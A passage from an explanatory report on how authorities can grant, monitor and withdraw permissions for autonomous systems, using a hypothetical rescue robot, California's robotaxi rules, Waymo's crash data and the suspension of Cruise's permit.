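*e*<sup>−(*N*/*k* + *n*)*r*</sup>

Each old mission therefore counts as 1/*k* of a new one. After 3,000 clean missions and an update that could at most double the danger, the robot needs 1,500 more clean missions to support the limit of 1 in 1,000 again. If the update could make it ten times as dangerous, the robot needs 2,700, so the old record saves only 300 missions.

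Testers can't measure *k* without running the missions they hope to avoid, so they have to justify its value based on what changed. They might defend a factor of two for a stricter speed limit in the runtime monitor. They probably couldn't defend any factor for retrained vision software, because retraining can introduce a fault that the old version didn't have.

It seems sensible to use regression tests alone for isolated, noncritical changes, to carry over a limited amount of earlier evidence for small changes that engineers fully understand, and to start a new count for anything retrained that could injure someone. The authority can keep the robot in service during a new count by returning the affected capability to closer supervision. This is also the best way to install an urgent repair, since leaving a known dangerous fault in place could be worse than using a version with little evidence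 behind it.

### Repairs and learning in service

The Department of Defense guidebook warns against a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which a program corrects safety failures only after they occur. Frequent updates make this approach tempting, but repairing everything that has gone wrong can leave a system almost as dangerous as before, as the example of 1,000 rare faults showed. The guidebook also warns that an impatient "fail fast" culture produces fragile solutions that fail in dangerous ways.

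Staged testing, like fly-fix-fly, relies on real missions to reveal faults, but the program does more before each mission and responds to near misses instead of waiting for injuries. The guidebook describes a team that was about to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews. The team then used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of working out what would happen if each control command came too early, came too late, lasted too long or never came. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. For example, it was sometimes unclear how the human and the software should hand over control, and the maneuver for returning control to the human might not have been safe.

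A system that keeps learning during operation would make the evidence about it unreliable even faster than updates do, because its behavior could change after any mission. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, including harmless brown ground. A system that mostly encounters routine situations may also forget its training for rare and important ones.

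Such systems would require endless retesting. Porter and colleagues also point out that a single machine collects too little experience to learn much. OpenAI's Dota 2 programs needed 10,000 years of play to reach a skill that typically takes a person 10,000 hours, almost 9,000 times as long. More efficient methods might have cut this by a factor of two or three. Porter and colleagues prefer scheduled retraining, which can draw on the whole fleet's experience.

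The guidebook is less opposed to learning in service, suggesting that a system that learns could have a significant advantage over an enemy who adapts quickly. This argument has some force in war but very little in a collapsed building, where nobody is trying to outwit the robot. If a program goes ahead with learning in service anyway, Porter and colleagues recommend recertifying the system at several levels, as the military does with people. Each unit would regularly run simple checks of critical behavior, an expert would run more detailed ones less often, and formally tested upgrades would periodically bring all the machines back to the same version.

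### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the largest example of staged testing on the public. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Rules released on April 28, 2026 require at least 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The company must also submit a structured case that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total required before driverless deployment at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one, including 200,000 in California.

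Driving these distances can reveal only gross faults. Even 100,000 miles without an event would rule out only event rates above about one in 33,000 miles, and Kalra and Paddock's comparison with human drivers required 275 million miles without a death. The argument for letting a car carry passengers must therefore rest mostly on the safety case and on what happens afterwards.

Under the rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet, hours or routes without revoking its permit, and companies must report system failures, unplanned stops and hard braking every month, according to Infobae's *California autorizó las pruebas y el despliegue comercial de camiones autónomos* (2026). Some changes require the company to have its permit modified. The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", but Covington points out that the rules don't define the term. Leaving it undefined lets the DMV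 act on dangers that nobody foresaw, but a company cannot know in advance what would lead the DMV to revoke its permit.

People outside the program can also challenge a decision to widen the system's permission. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, are suing the California DMV over the part of its rules that lets companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

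#### Results and failures

Waymo has carried passengers without a driver for years, and its results are encouraging. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. They estimated the human rates from police records, adjusting for unreported crashes and for where in each city Waymo drives. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

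The researchers worked for Waymo, and the human rates depend on their adjustments. But the study went through peer review, and Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data. Differences this large would be hard to explain by the adjustments alone. The study covers too little driving to compare deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 fatal crashes over the same distance. Comparing crashes also leaves out other kinds of failure.

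Several of these problems appeared only as the fleets grew. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that driverless cars blocked emergency responders and drove into crime scenes, and that one made an illegal U-turn in front of police in San Bruno. The officers couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. In Austin, where Waymo began service in 2025, the school district reported that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times that autumn. Waymo changed the software and issued a recall, but the district reported more violations after the change. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026. Near misses and traffic violations belong in the record because a crash count would have missed every illegal pass in which no child was in the road.

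California's new rules respond to some of these failures. Police can now send the manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must inform the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the car put others in danger, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*. Local officials can order cars out of an emergency area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. From 2028, companies will also face fines of up to $10,000 if their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Testers could easily have tested for these failures before expansion, for example by staging a fire scene on a closed street, but someone would first have had to anticipate them.

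#### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, is the clearest case of withdrawal. On August 10, 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after crashes, including one with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its designers intended it to pull over after a crash, which is usually a sensible fallback. But the software had misjudged the kind of collision, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) as it tried to pull over, injuring her further.

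The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials the video only up to the initial stop, but Cruise disputed this account. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

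The case shows the difficulty with positive trust balance, in which an authority allows operation on incomplete evidence and depends on the developer to report what goes wrong. A misleading report is therefore a reason to withdraw permission, even if engineers can fix the fault in a week. For the same reason, the authority that oversees the rescue robots should receive recordings directly from them.

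### After the last gate

Once the robot has all its permissions, the authority still needs to know whether it is getting safer. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends growth curves, which plot measures such as major failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time. In one common model, the total number of events after *t* missions is *at*<sup>*b*</sup>. The rate of events is constant if *b* is 1 and falls over time if *b* is less than 1.

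Suppose the robots cause eight events in their first 1,000 missions and 16 in their first 4,000. Events doubled while missions quadrupled, so *b* = 0.5. The average rate so far is one event in 250 missions, but the current rate is *b* times the average, or 1 in 500. If the trend continues, the rate will reach 1 in 1,000 after 16,000 missions in total. Ten robots would take more than 11 years to complete the remaining 12,000, so the program would have to speed up its improvements or settle for a narrower permission.

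The guidebook warns that a poorly chosen model gives unreliable results and that most models ignore changes in the environment. The curve would also improve if commanders sent the robots to easier buildings or crews reported fewer of the events that occurred. Testers should therefore plot each type of building separately and check a sample of missions for unreported events.

Trends are too slow to protect people from a sudden fault. Even the rule of three events in 500 missions has only a 46% chance per block of catching a robot five times worse than the limit, and the ten robots take almost six months to complete a block. Koopman and Wagner recommend safety performance indicators, measurements tied to the claims in the safety case. If the case for the rescue robot assumes that a medic answers every call for help within 30 seconds, the service should measure the response times. When responses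 start to take two minutes, part of the argument for the robot's safety has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

The authority can agree on the response to each warning before the robot enters full service:

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| A death or serious injury that the robot may have caused | All robots stop using that capability the same day |
| A near miss with a new cause | Closer supervision until engineers understand it |
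| A measurement that contradicts the safety case | No further widening, and a review within a week |
| An unapproved change to software or hardware | The affected robots stay at the station |
| The permission's expiration date | The permission ends unless someone justifies renewing it |

The guidebook also recommends continuing to test a system after it enters service, through regular exercises in difficult conditions and teams that try to make it fail. Exercises are especially useful for rare tasks. If a robot moves a casualty only once in fifty missions, a fault in its arm could go unnoticed for many missions before a real rescue reveals it.

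Withdrawing a permission is easy if it means switching off one capability, but harder if it means going back to an earlier version of the software. The old version has to work with the current sensors and maps, and its record still applies only if the surroundings have not changed much. Testers should rehearse the rollback on one robot after every update, and no robot should change versions during a mission.

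The rescue service also has to be able to work without the robots. If crews have relied on them for years, fewer firefighters will know how to search a dark building by hand, and commanders will be reluctant to switch the robots off even when the evidence justifies it. Regular missions without robots would preserve those skills and give evaluators recent data on human performance to compare with the robots' performance.
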